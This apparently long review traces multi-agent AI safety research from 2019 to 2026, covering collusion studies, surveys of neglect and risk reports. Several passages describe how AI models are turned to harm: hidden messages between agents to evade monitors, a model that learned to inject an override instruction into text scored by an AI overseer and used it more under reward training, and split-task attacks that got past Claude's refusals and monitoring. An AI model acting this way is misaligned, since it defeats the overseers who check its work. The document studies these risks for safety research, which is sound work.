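Motwani and co-authors, in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), studied cooperation that people would want to prevent, while the other experiments tested whether agents could cooperate when people wanted them to. Some proposals for safer AI use one model to check another's work, or let people read what agents write to each other. Both methods lose much of their value if two models can use steganography, which means hiding a message in text that looks ordinary.

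Motwani and co-authors formally defined secret collusion between AI models, worked out which skills two models would need for it, and tested a range of language models for those skills. Most had little ability of this kind, but GPT-4 was clearly more capable than the rest. The team therefore recommended that developers keep testing new models. They also proposed countermeasures, though the study's main contribution was measuring these abilities. Schroeder de Witt and the Foundation's Hammond were among the co-authors.

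These tests are most useful as an early warning. A model that cannot hide a message when asked to is unlikely to do so in secret, but a high score does not show that models in use are colluding, because a model able to hide messages may never have a reason to. GPT-4 was among the leading models when the team tested it, so these results, like GovSim's, concerned systems that people were using at the time. They are weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

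### How much a small game can show

One objection to all of this work is that toy games reveal little about agents in the real world. A company's purchasing agent has contracts, records of past dealings and an employer whom others can sue, rather than a choice between two moves with known payoffs. Training data may also contain so much about the prisoner's dilemma that a language model recognises the game and plays as the textbooks recommend. A low score may have nothing to do with cooperation, as when Gemma lost track of its task or a weak model could not work out how many fish to leave.

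Piatti and colleagues accept that real lakes and pastures are much more complicated than their scenarios. But they argue that simple scenarios make it easier to see why cooperation fails, that open-ended conversation is already a step towards realism, and that even the simple version was hard for the models of 2024. Garcia Segura and colleagues chose two-move games because these capture the basic incentives and allow exact measurement. They also list the lack of language and of richer payoffs among their study's limits.

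These replies are convincing about mechanisms. If a learning agent can be taught to accept 0.10 points a round when it could have had 1, this kind of exploitation is possible, and designers of more complicated systems should look out for it. But researchers cannot learn from such games, however many they run, how often it will happen outside the laboratory. Research on pricing had the same problem until economists compared simulated markets with the margins of German petrol stations. The experiments on shaping, shared resources and hidden messages included no such field data.

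Whether better models will avoid these failures also depends on whether a lack of skill caused them. The weak models that emptied the lake lacked foresight, and the 2025 repeat suggests that better models need less help. Hammond and colleagues likewise expected general progress to fix many coordination failures. But the agent that learned extortion, the contest entry that killed a stranger and GPT-4's ability to hide messages are cases where more capable agents were better at doing harm. Those results also came from toy settings, but progress in AI gives no reason to expect the problem to go away by itself.

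## 2019 to 2026: how surveys of AI safety counted multi-agent work

A 2024 survey of safety papers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic found none on multi-agent safety, even though most of the people who built Melting Pot worked at DeepMind. Surveys like this are the closest available measure of neglect. Before them, the claim that multi-agent safety was neglected rested on the judgement of people in the field and on small checks, such as Critch and Krueger's 2020 review of five research agendas. But surveyors have to decide which work to count and how to categorise it, and in a small field those decisions can completely change the result.

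### No papers out of 80

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. They wrote the report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. They included technical work on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse, and assigned each paper to the best fit among 11 categories.

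Thirty-one of the papers were about better ways to use human feedback, and 19 were about interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's reasoning from its internal workings. Another 10 were about robustness and 9 about safety tests. None were about multi-agent safety, and none were about control, meaning ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to do something its developer does not want.

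The search method explains part of the count of zero. Delaney and colleagues went through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. "Melting Pot 2.0", a later version of DeepMind's games, has none of those terms in its title. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their count understates what the companies do, and name four relevant papers from the period that DeepMind employees wrote or contributed to.

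Adding these four would give multi-agent safety 4 papers out of 84, or about 5 percent, and move it from last place to fifth. But a looser search would probably add papers to other categories too, so this is not a better estimate. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, but a search for safety papers was likely to miss its work because the team did not describe it in terms of safety or large-scale risks.

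A fault in the mapping's code had also left relevant papers out of an earlier version, which covered 61 papers according to IAPS's web summary, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. After the correction, interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy commented under Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the mapping, that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability output. Interpretability would be a large category even without those papers, but an omission of that size could leave a small category with no papers instead of a few.

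Papers from three companies are also a poor guide to the whole field. Delaney and colleagues found only two papers on unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model. Another commenter on *IAPS* would not have been surprised if outside researchers had published more than 90 in the same period.

The mapping's analysis of incentives is more useful than the count, because the analysis does not depend on finding every paper. When one company's system fails, people know whom to blame, but responsibility may be unclear when a failure comes from the interaction of several companies' systems. Each company then has less reason to worry about its reputation, and regulators find it harder to write rules. Companies might also have to test a remedy together, which could raise antitrust concerns and expose trade secrets. But customers will want agents that deal well with other agents.

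Delaney and colleagues concluded that companies would probably not become much more interested in multi-agent safety, and that it might progress slowly without outside money. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks a similar question about possible grants, which is whether the work is likely to be done anyway. The tests that developers now run before releasing a model are better evidence on this prediction than a count of papers from before mid-2024.

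### What 53 experts would fund

In *Expert Survey*, another IAPS study, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 technical areas. Of the 515 people they invited, 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Participants scored each area's importance from 1 to 5, based on how strongly they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion in damage. They also scored its tractability, based on how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

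O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to rank the areas. Measuring and testing the behaviour of groups of agents scored 4.43 for importance and 4.14 for tractability, so it ranked seventh with 18.35 out of 25. The table lists all the areas they classed as multi-agent interactions, followed by those they classed as cooperative AI and mechanism design. Mechanism design means setting rules, such as a limit on how many tables Ana and Ben's assistants can book, under which self-interested participants produce a good result.

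| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 7 | 4.43 | 4.14 | 7 |
| Multi-agent security | 8 | 4.57 | 4.00 | 6–7 |
| Safety and emergent abilities in groups of agents | 11 | 4.57 | 3.86 | 7 |
| Transparency and communication protocols | 16 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4–5 |
| Collusion and emergent collective behaviour | 17 | 4.43 | 3.80 | 5–7 |
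| Network effects and destabilising dynamics | 18 | 4.33 | 3.83 | 6 |
| Peer incentives and automated mechanism design | 56 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 4 |
| Human-AI interaction and collaboration | 57 | 3.20 | 3.50 | 4–5 |
| Mechanism design and multi-agent communication | 64 | 2.80 | 3.50 | 4–5 |

The six areas near the top are mostly about dangers, and the three lower ones are mostly about helping people and machines work together. The definition of importance favours dangers, since the scale starts at 100 deaths and doesn't count better cooperation in everyday life. The gap is still odd, because mechanism design is one of the main ways to prevent the failures the experts considered so important.

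It may have arisen because different people rated the two categories. Participants chose the fields in which they had expertise, and each area in the table had at most seven raters, so a small change in scores can make a large difference to the ranking. If one of the seven people who rated multi-agent metrics had given that area a 3 for importance instead of a 5, it would have dropped from 7th place to 14th.

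People may rate their own field highly, but that cannot fully explain the high multi-agent scores. O'Brien and colleagues started their invitations with researchers who were first authors on the papers used as examples of each area. For multi-agent interactions, these papers included Calvano's pricing experiment, Motwani's study of secret collusion and an article by Critch. But the people who chose cooperative AI were also rating a field they knew, and they gave it middling scores.

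A more serious problem is that researchers who think single-agent alignment must come first probably work on it, and would have selected that category to rate instead of these areas. The ranking therefore compares how strongly each group believes in its own subject, and reflects little of the disagreement between Critch and Christiano about whether multi-agent work can wait.

O'Brien and colleagues left 29 of the 105 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them. These included all four areas on accountability, which Critch had scored in 2020 as both very helpful and badly neglected. The six areas in the multi-agent category all ranked in the top 30, but mechanism design and multi-agent communication, which was outside that category, came 64th out of 76. IAPS's *Expert Survey*, the web summary, states that all multi-agent research areas ranked in the top 30, which is true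 only of the areas in that category.

The survey also did not ask how much work already existed in each area, so researchers could agree that a subject was important and would benefit from another $10 million even if it was already crowded. O'Brien and colleagues were adding their own judgement to the scores when they recommended funding multi-agent testbeds and called such work undercapitalised.

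### Nine tests out of 40

By contrast, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found more tests mainly about multi-agent risks than about any other kind. It catalogued 40 safety benchmarks, or standard tests, for agents based on language models, published between April 2023 and March 2026, and assigned each to one or more of ten kinds of risk. Nine tests were mainly about multi-agent risks. Memory came next with seven, and robustness had none.

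Going by the dates in Li and colleagues' citations, eight of the nine tests that were mainly about multi-agent risks are from 2025 and early 2026. They made up 26 percent of the 31 tests from that period, up from 11 percent (one of nine) in 2023 and 2024. If one more of the early tests had been about groups of agents, the earlier share would have been 22 percent and there would be hardly any rise. The growth in the total number of multi-agent tests, from one to nine, is much more certain than the growth in their share.

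Four of the nine tests examine whether an attacker can turn a group of agents to harmful ends, for example by corrupting one member. Three are about collusion, and two are about agents revealing private information to one another. These are multi-agent problems that single-agent tests can miss. In AgentLeak, one of the privacy tests, auditors who looked only at the group's final output would have missed 41.7 percent of the violations, because much of the private information leaked in messages between agents. In SafeAgents, another of the nine tests, attacks on a coding task succeeded 83.7 percent of the time against a centrally directed team and 62.5 percent of the time against a single agent.

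None of the nine is mainly about a situation like Ana and Ben's, where nobody attacks, spies or colludes and loyal agents still leave their users worse off. Li and colleagues' list omits GovSim, Melting Pot and the Concordia contest. They included only tests that explicitly measure safety, security or alignment and that involve agents based on language models, which Melting Pot's original agents were not. The list is therefore good evidence that multi-agent security has become an active research area, but not that cooperation has.

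Li and colleagues warn that counts like theirs overstate how thoroughly researchers have tested each risk. All nine multi-agent tests run in isolated simulations and give agents a restricted set of tools. Six measure only safety, so an agent that refused every request could get a good score. Only two of the nine had appeared in peer-reviewed form by early 2026. No test measures cascading failures, in which one agent's mistake spreads through a group, although this is a standard example of multi-agent risk.

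There is also reason to doubt that many tests together measure safety. Li and colleagues ran 12 models through four of the single-agent tests and compared the rankings. Their measure of agreement was 0.10, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly and values close to 0 mean they are unrelated. Grok 4.20, for example, ranked last at refusing harmful tasks but first at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in its data. The study did not compare rankings across the multi-agent tests, so it doesn't show whether those agree any better.

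### The figures side by side

Many of the best-known overviews of AI safety do not rank the problems they describe. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about the first International AI Safety Report, the 2025 Singapore Consensus and a 2024 review of language-model safety by Usman Anwar and co-authors. These documents list multi-agent risk but do not show how much work it receives.

The latest edition of the Singapore document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), is a partial exception. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI developers and government institutes. A companion report lists multi-agent stability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The executive summary does not include multi-agent risk among the three research priorities it names as critical after the events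 of the past year, which are misuse, models that anyone can download, and AI systems that resist oversight.

The table gives the available figures by year of publication.

| Year | Survey | Items counted | Multi-agent or cooperative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Critch and Krueger | 5 research agendas from 2014 to 2018 | 1 of 5 touched on AI that serves several stakeholders |
| 2024 | Delaney and colleagues | 80 company papers from 2022 to 2024 | 0 of 80 |
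| 2025 | O'Brien and colleagues | 76 ranked research areas | 6 multi-agent areas, 7th to 18th; 3 cooperative areas, 56th to 64th |
| 2026 | Li and colleagues | 40 safety tests for agents from 2023 to 2026 | 9 of 40, or 23 percent |
| 2026 | Casper and Mindermann | 10 principles for managing agents | 1 of 10 |

The figures in the column rise from zero to almost a quarter, but they cannot show whether multi-agent work took a larger share of AI safety research in 2024 than in 2020. Each row counts something different, such as company papers, research areas or tests, and no survey in the table repeated an earlier one with the same method.

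Li and colleagues' list is the only evidence that multi-agent work increased after Hammond and colleagues published their report in February 2025, and it covers only tests. The list cannot show that the report caused the increase. Some of the 2025 tests were probably under way before the report appeared, and companies were releasing many more agents at the time, which would have given researchers a reason to test groups of agents anyway.

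Estimates of staff are too rough to fill the gap. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a list of research agendas, puts the number of people working on evaluations at "100+". It gives an estimate of 1 to 10 for one small project, whose leader replied under the review that the right number was 2. A project of that size could quadruple and still fall within the estimate. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also lists the number of papers for each agenda, including 34 for tests of capabilities, 13 for tests of autonomy and 6 for tests of knowledge about weapons. Those numbers are more precise, but they depend on how the compilers divide the field into agendas.

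### What happens to a paper with two subjects

Much multi-agent work belongs to more than one subject, so how a survey assigns papers to categories can matter as much as how it searches for them. In a hypothetical set of 100 safety papers, 10 deal with interaction among agents, and 6 of those 10 are also about security. If each paper can go in only one category and the surveyor puts those 6 under security, the multi-agent share is 4 percent instead of 10. Delaney and colleagues allowed only one category per paper. Li and colleagues allowed a test to count in several categories, so their totals add up to 49 for 40 tests. This difference may explain part of the gap between 0 and 23 percent.

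Surveys of AI safety probably miss more multi-agent work in security than in any other field. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), for example, is listed first under cryptography and security. It covers secret collusion through hidden messages and attacks that look harmless when each agent is considered separately. Its central argument is that securing agents one at a time cannot prevent such threats. That is the usual argument for multi-agent safety, but a survey that separates safety from security could leave the paper out.

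Casper and Mindermann's agenda also spreads multi-agent work across other topics. Its summary for policymakers lists monitoring groups of agents under cyber misuse, and adversarial testing of several agents working together under agents in the economy. The main report has a section heading for infrastructure and institutions for AI agents, but none for multi-agent safety.

Surveys also differ in what they mean by "governance". *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. It uses "AI governance research" for technical and applied work on safety and reliability, which Delaney and colleagues would call safety research. Its figures could differ widely from those of a survey that keeps governance separate, even if both covered the same papers.

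Work from economics and game theory is the hardest to classify. O'Brien and colleagues treated Calvano's pricing experiment as an example of research on collusion between AI agents. Delaney and colleagues would have excluded it because no AI company produced it. Either choice is defensible. But if a survey leaves out economics, security and DeepMind's work on games, its finding that almost nobody studies multi-agent safety mostly reflects how few people use that name for their work.

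### How independent the surveys are

The surveys shared many sources, so their agreement about the gap makes up for their individual weaknesses less than agreement among independent surveys would. Delaney and colleagues read ARCHES and the review by Anwar and co-authors, among other agendas, before drawing up their categories. O'Brien and colleagues took their first list of research areas largely from the same review, and cited Hammond and colleagues when interpreting the high multi-agent scores. Li and colleagues cited the same Hammond report when describing multi-agent risk. Strauss and colleagues took their Anthropic and OpenAI papers from Delaney's collection, so any papers it missed could be missing from their study too.

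Some of the people who first complained that multi-agent safety was neglected also helped with the surveys. Manheim commented on a draft of the company mapping, and Krueger, the co-author of ARCHES, gave feedback on the expert survey, as did Anwar. Such overlap is normal in a small field, and it made sense to consult them, but it means that the repeated appearance of a multi-agent category in the surveys is weak evidence that many people reached the same conclusion independently.

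The counts are less open to this objection. Even if Delaney and colleagues copied the category, they still found 20 papers to put in it. Li and colleagues assembled their own set of tests, and the 53 experts gave their own scores. So the surveyors mostly inherited what to look for, but they found quite different amounts of it.

### When a zero means "not yet"

A low count may also reflect a sensible decision to do other work first, and a zero in one year need not mean lasting neglect. Control research, for example, also had no papers in the company mapping. The idea was new, and in 2024 Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper that explicitly presented itself as control research. They expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed that it was promising. By May 2025, Google DeepMind and staff at the UK AI Security Institute had endorsed the approach, according to O'Brien and colleagues.

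Multi-agent safety was not as new, since Manheim had published his paper in 2018, but few advanced agents were in use before mid-2024. A company that chose to wait for that reason would look the same in the mapping as one that had never considered the problem, because both would have published nothing.

The experts' scores are some evidence against waiting for more advanced agents. They rated the six multi-agent areas between 3.8 and 4.25 for tractability, so on average they roughly agreed that $10 million would bring measurable progress within two years. Experts who thought the research had to wait would probably have given lower scores. But the scores reflect only the beliefs of a few people who had chosen the subject.

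By 2026 the argument that agents were rare no longer applied. Casper and Mindermann describe a sharp rise in the use of increasingly autonomous agents during 2025, which continued into 2026. They also report that methods for managing the risks of agents differ greatly in maturity. Companies can readily adopt existing tools for some principles, but practices for multi-agent systems are still "an area of ongoing research". This judgement comes closer than any of the counts to Critch's idea of neglect, which compares an area's progress with what people need from it.

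## 2025: the reports on multi-agent risk

Both the expert survey and the list of safety tests cited "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI", which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025. Its 44 authors included Clifton, Foerster, Leibo and Conitzer. In the report, Hammond and colleagues wanted to explain how the harm would come about and, where possible, illustrate each risk with a real event or an experiment, whereas the 2020 agendas had mostly set out research that needed doing.

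They left out any risk, however serious, that could arise in essentially the same way from a single AI system. They would exclude a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, for example, but include ten chatbots that repeat one another's bad advice until each seems to have nine independent sources for it. They left out alignment for the same reason, since they treat it as a problem of single systems.

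### Three failures and seven causes

The report's three failure modes (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) differ in how far the agents' goals agree and in whether people want the agents to cooperate. When goals are completely opposed, there is no failure of cooperation to study, because any agreement that helped one agent would hurt another.

Hammond and colleagues then describe seven risk factors, which can lead to more than one of these failures. The first is information asymmetry, where one agent knows something another does not. Suppose Ana's assistant has reserved a table that is worth $10 to her, and Ben wants it. Her assistant knows only that Ben would pay at most $20 or at most $40, with equal probability. Asking for $20 guarantees a sale and gains Ana $10, while asking for $40 sells half the time and gains her $15 on average. So it asks for $40, and if Ben would pay only $20,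 there is no sale, though a price of $15 would have left both of them better off. Ben's assistant could say that he will pay only $20, but it would have reason to say so even if he would pay $40, so a cleverer assistant would face the same choice.

Network effects can turn a small local fault into a large one. In one study the report describes, a single doctored image could take over a network of up to a million agents, because each agent that received it passed it on. If the number of affected agents doubles every round, the image reaches a million agents in 20 rounds.

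Selection pressures come from developers and users, who keep the agents that do well and discard the rest. If an agent spends $1 to make a rival lose $3, its owner is $1 poorer, but the agent gains $2 relative to the rival. Owners who keep whichever agent beats the others may therefore end up with spiteful agents without intending to. In another experiment the report describes, successful strategies passed from one generation of agents to the next. Claude agents kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, GPT-4 agents started at about 70 percent and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60 percent.

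The fourth factor, destabilising dynamics, arises when agents keep adapting to one another. Q-learning, the method behind the best-known pricing experiment, settles on the best behaviour under modest conditions if only one agent is learning, but with several learners it may keep cycling instead of settling. Fast agents also leave people little time to step in. In the crash of May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

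Commitment, the fifth, can be dangerous because a threat is most believable when nobody can call it off. This gives governments and companies a reason to remove people from the decision. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. In 2003 an American missile defence system in Iraq shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to overrule it but didn't because they trusted it.

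Emergent agency means that a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has. For example, three programs that separately plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals might together design a poison. Hammond and colleagues call this part of the report speculative. They knew of no case in which a group of advanced agents had clearly become an agent in its own right, and emergent agency is the only factor whose section has no case study.

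The evidence is better for the last factor, security. Jones and co-authors tried to get language models to write code with deliberate weaknesses. No model working alone succeeded more than 3 percent of the time. When the researchers split the work between a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker one that did not, the pair succeeded 43 percent of the time. The capable model did the difficult parts, which looked harmless, and the weaker one did the rest.

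### Three experiments of its own

The report has 13 case studies, of which three were new and ten retold earlier work or events.

| Origin | Case studies |
|---|---|
| New experiments (3) | Driving rules; rewriting the news; attacks on an overseer |
| Earlier research (8) | Shared resources; military escalation; German petrol prices; hidden messages; manipulation of financial markets; infectious attacks; cooperation across generations; combinations of safe models |
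| Historical events (2) | The 2010 crash; automated weapons |

Members of the team had co-written at least three of the eight earlier studies. They ran their own experiments only where they could find no suitable example. They did some of this work at a hackathon in 2023, which probably explains why they used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which were already old when the report came out.

In the driving experiment, GPT-4 wrote the material used to train one copy of GPT-3.5 on American traffic rules and another on Indian rules. Another model described pictures of the road to them, and each copy then chose a move, such as changing lane or keeping its speed. The trained pair failed in 31 of 40 runs and the untrained pair in 2, a difference far too large to be chance. But the design made that difference very likely, because the team had taught the two models to pull over to opposite sides. The team did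 not report results for two models trained on the same country's rules, which would have shown how much of the failure came from the mismatch and how much from the training itself.

In the second experiment, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour. After each rewrite, the model used the new text to answer ten factual questions about the original story. Its score fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth version. On average, each rewrite lost only about 6 percent of the remaining correct answers, which an editor who compared each version with the last might accept. But people also drop facts when they rewrite news stories humorously, and the team did not test human writers. A single program could lose just as much by rewriting its own work eight times, so the experiment only just fits the report's rule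 about scope.

The third experiment is the most relevant to AI safety, because many safety proposals use one model to check another. The team trained a small version of Llama 2 on 120 invented documents, such as newspaper articles and emails, which mentioned that people can manipulate language models by telling them to ignore their instructions and output the number 1000. The team then asked the model for film reviews that would get the highest possible score on a scale from 0 to 10. The model never used the trick when told that a person would do the scoring, but when told that another language model would, it used the trick in about 4 percent of its reviews and got a score of 1000. When asked for the lowest possible score, it adapted the trick and got −1000.

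The model had learned how to cheat from the documents, but nobody had told it to cheat. When the team rewarded it for high scores in further training, it quickly began to attempt the attack more often. The scorer was a slightly larger Llama 2 model, so the success rate is a poor guide to how well today's overseers would do. But the experiment shows that a model can learn an attack from ordinary-looking text and use it only where it might work.

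### The claim of neglect

Hammond and colleagues wrote that multi-agent risks had been neglected because advanced agents were rare and single agents still posed unsolved problems. If those were the only reasons, attention would probably grow without special effort once advanced agents became common.

The report's discussion of governance contains a better reason for calling the neglect systematic, as the report does. Private companies will probably do too little about problems they can only solve together. Delaney and colleagues had concluded much the same in 2024. This reason would still apply if agents were widespread.

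The report gives no count to show that the risks were understudied, but it cites well-known surveys of AI risk that deal mainly with individual systems. It also states that, to the team's knowledge, developers tested the security of their leading models only one at a time. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in *New Report*, its announcement of the publication, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

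### What it added and what it left out

The report gave much more space than the 2020 agendas did to collusion, security, and ideas from the study of complex systems, such as feedback loops and cascades. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" had treated cooperation mainly as something to increase. Manheim had described attacks in 2018 and Drexler had discussed collusion in 2019, but nobody had covered these topics together at this length.

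Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that their report almost entirely leaves out the benefits of having many agents. Several agents may be harder to disable than one, and they may spread the gains from AI more widely. A government choosing between one powerful system and many smaller ones would need to weigh these benefits against the risks the report describes.

They also set alignment aside, so they do not compare its importance with that of multi-agent risk, which Critch and Christiano had disagreed about. They do argue that alignment is not enough, and that capable, aligned agents with almost identical goals can still cause a disaster. A puzzle called the traveller's dilemma shows how. Suppose Ana's and Ben's assistants each name a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100, and both users receive the lower amount. If the numbers differ, the user whose assistant named the lower one gets $2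 extra and the other gets $2 less.

Ana's and Ben's payments never differ by more than $4, so their interests are nearly the same. If both assistants name 100, each user gets $100. But Ana's assistant can get her $101 by naming 99, and Ben's assistant then does better by naming 98. If both keep reasoning this way, they end up naming 2, and each user gets $2. If the limit were $1 million instead of $100, each user would lose almost $1 million. People who play this game often name high numbers anyway, and two assistants that could make a binding agreement could easily avoid the bad outcome. The example supports the claim that such disasters are possible, but Christiano could fairly ask why capable assistants would not find a way to agree.

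### Security, markets and patchwork AGI

In May 2025, Schroeder de Witt, who had led the report's section on security, posted *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* with more than 20 co-authors. To illustrate the danger of hidden messages, they describe two agents that use innocent-looking posts on a shared message board to plan how to deceive the man they are talking to.

The paper mainly offers researchers a classification of threats, a directory of open problems and a framework for governance. It deliberately includes threats that few people have seen in practice. The background section also describes an older method that has been used in practice, the security game, in which a defender randomizes patrols, knowing that an attacker will study the pattern. Suppose one guard protects two terminals, and an attack on the unguarded one does 3 units of damage at terminal A or 1 at terminal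 B. If the guard always stays at A, the attacker goes to B and does 1 unit. If the guard is at A three-quarters of the time, at random times, an attack on either terminal does only 0.75 units on average. Researchers had deployed a model of this kind at Los Angeles International Airport by 2008.

In September, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), nearly all of them at Google DeepMind, considered in *Virtual Agent Economies* what would happen when AI agents trade with one another on a large scale. They sort agent economies by whether somebody designed them and by how easily problems can spread from them to the human economy. They expect that, unless people act, an unplanned agent economy will emerge with few barriers between it and the human one, so a crash among agents could quickly harm everybody. No single company can put up these barriers, because they only work if others respect them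 too.

One of their proposals would help Ana and Ben. Two assistants that want the same booking could bid for it in a special currency, and the one that gives way could spend what it earns on something its user wants more. Suppose a table this Saturday is worth 8 to Ben and 5 to Ana, and a table next Saturday is worth 5 to Ben and 8 to Ana. If they toss a coin each week, each can expect 6.5 in total over the two weeks. If Ana's assistant sells its claim this week and uses the currency to buy next week's table, each gets 8.

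Such a market needs a defence against people who create fake identities to collect extra starting budgets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, which might mean an iris scan. They also cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals, so equal budgets would not guarantee equal treatment. The paper offers designs for others to test and mentions a few early trials of similar auctions.

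In December, four of the same researchers co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of limited agents. For example, one agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them, and a fourth divide up the work and write the report. None of them could do the whole job alone. A network that could do this across enough kinds of task would be generally intelligent, but no test of a single model would reveal it.

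They propose four layers of defence: rules for the market in which agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text makes searches worse for everyone, so it would pay a fee that rises with the amount of repetition. An agent that takes on a risky task would first deposit money, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Overseers would keep some of their alarm thresholds secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

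The paper acknowledges that several layers of defence help most if they fail for different reasons. If four layers each miss 10 percent of dangerous events, one event in 10,000 gets past all of them when the misses are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same events. Several of the proposed defences rely on AI judges and overseers, and Hammond and colleagues warn that many AI systems will run on a few similar models and share those models' weaknesses. The true figure could be much closer to one in ten.

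Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful system, because people can regulate what passes between agents more easily than what happens inside a model. Schroeder de Witt and his co-authors give a reason to doubt this, because agents that can hide messages in ordinary text may look innocent even to someone who reads everything they send. Neither paper tests whether a group is easier to govern. "Distributional AGI Safety" contains no experiment, and it describes itself as a call to action and many of its measures as not yet fully developed.

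### A method for organisations

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, was written for organisations starting to connect several agents. The Australian government commissioned the study. Its premise is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), a web page about the study, identifies six failure modes. It also stresses validity, meaning whether an assessment measures what it is supposed to. Elsewhere, the department gives examples of these failures, such as groupthink, shared blind spots, and one unreliable agent that derails a long process. If three agents built on the same model check an invoice, they may all miss the same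 mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

Gradient's paper comes closest of the 2025 papers to offering a method, because it is meant to help organisations assess their own systems. Its examples are mostly failures within an organisation's own team of agents, which the organisation already has good reason to fix. Agents from different organisations pose the harder problem, which Gradient took up in a 2026 follow-up study. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the follow-up distinguishes agents under one organisation's control, agents under shared rules, and agents that meet in open environments. The department says the Australian AI Safety Institute chose the study as its first publication.

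### The worth of a list

Critch and Krueger had listed 29 research directions in 2020, and Hammond and colleagues listed 40. Neither list had an overall ranking, so a donor who could fund only three directions would get little help in choosing them. Several of the papers also share authors. Matija Franklin, for example, contributed to the Hammond report and to both of the Google DeepMind papers, so the conclusion they share, that the subject needs more attention, does not come from separate groups.

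A list also takes less effort than a solution, and it is harder to prove wrong, because an experiment can show that a remedy fails, while a category can stay on a list even if nobody ever finds a case that fits it. Hammond and colleagues say their seven factors overlap and may be incomplete. For instance, they file the driving experiment under information asymmetries and selection pressures as well as miscoordination.

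A good classification can still prevent serious mistakes. The two driving models and the German petrol stations both involved automated systems that interacted in ways that left people worse off. Someone who didn't separate the cases by incentives might prescribe the same remedy for both. The driving models had no reason to lie to each other, so they could have cleared the road if one had announced which way it was going. Letting petrol stations make announcements to each other would make it easier for them to keep prices high, which would cost drivers money.

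A classification also makes missing evidence easier to notice. The report gives emergent agency its own section, so a reader can see that this risk has no case study, and a funder can decide whether to pay for a first experiment or wait for a sign that the risk is real.

Another reason to write such papers early is that companies were still settling in 2025 how agents from different developers would communicate. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* compares the situation with ordinary computer security, which began by chasing viruses after they had spread and later moved to systems that give each program as little access as possible. Such limits are easier to build in before thousands of companies depend on a protocol. The drawback is that designers will guard against some threats that never materialise.

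Single-agent safety offers an encouraging precedent. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in 2016 by Dario Amodei and co-authors, was also mainly a list. Two of its headings, reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designers want) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check), later became large areas of research. But reward hacking makes products worse, so AI companies had a commercial reason to work on it. The 2025 papers helped to inspire a $10 million funding call the following year, and problems whose harm is spread across several companies are likely to need that kind of outside support for longer.

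## 2025 to 2026: agents that acted together in tests and in the world

In November 2025, nine months after the Cooperative AI Foundation published its report on multi-agent risk, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for cyber espionage. As Anderson explains in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), the group had Claude break the work into small tasks that looked harmless, then had other Claude agents carry them out. This got past both Claude's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring.

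Jones and co-authors had already produced a similar effect in the laboratory with two models. In the real campaign, people set up and directed the agents, so the agents did not misbehave on their own. The hackers could probably have given the pieces of the task to a single agent in separate conversations. The campaign is good evidence that monitoring one agent's work at a time can miss the harm in the combined work, but it provides little evidence about how agents behave when they interact.

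### The break-in at Hugging Face

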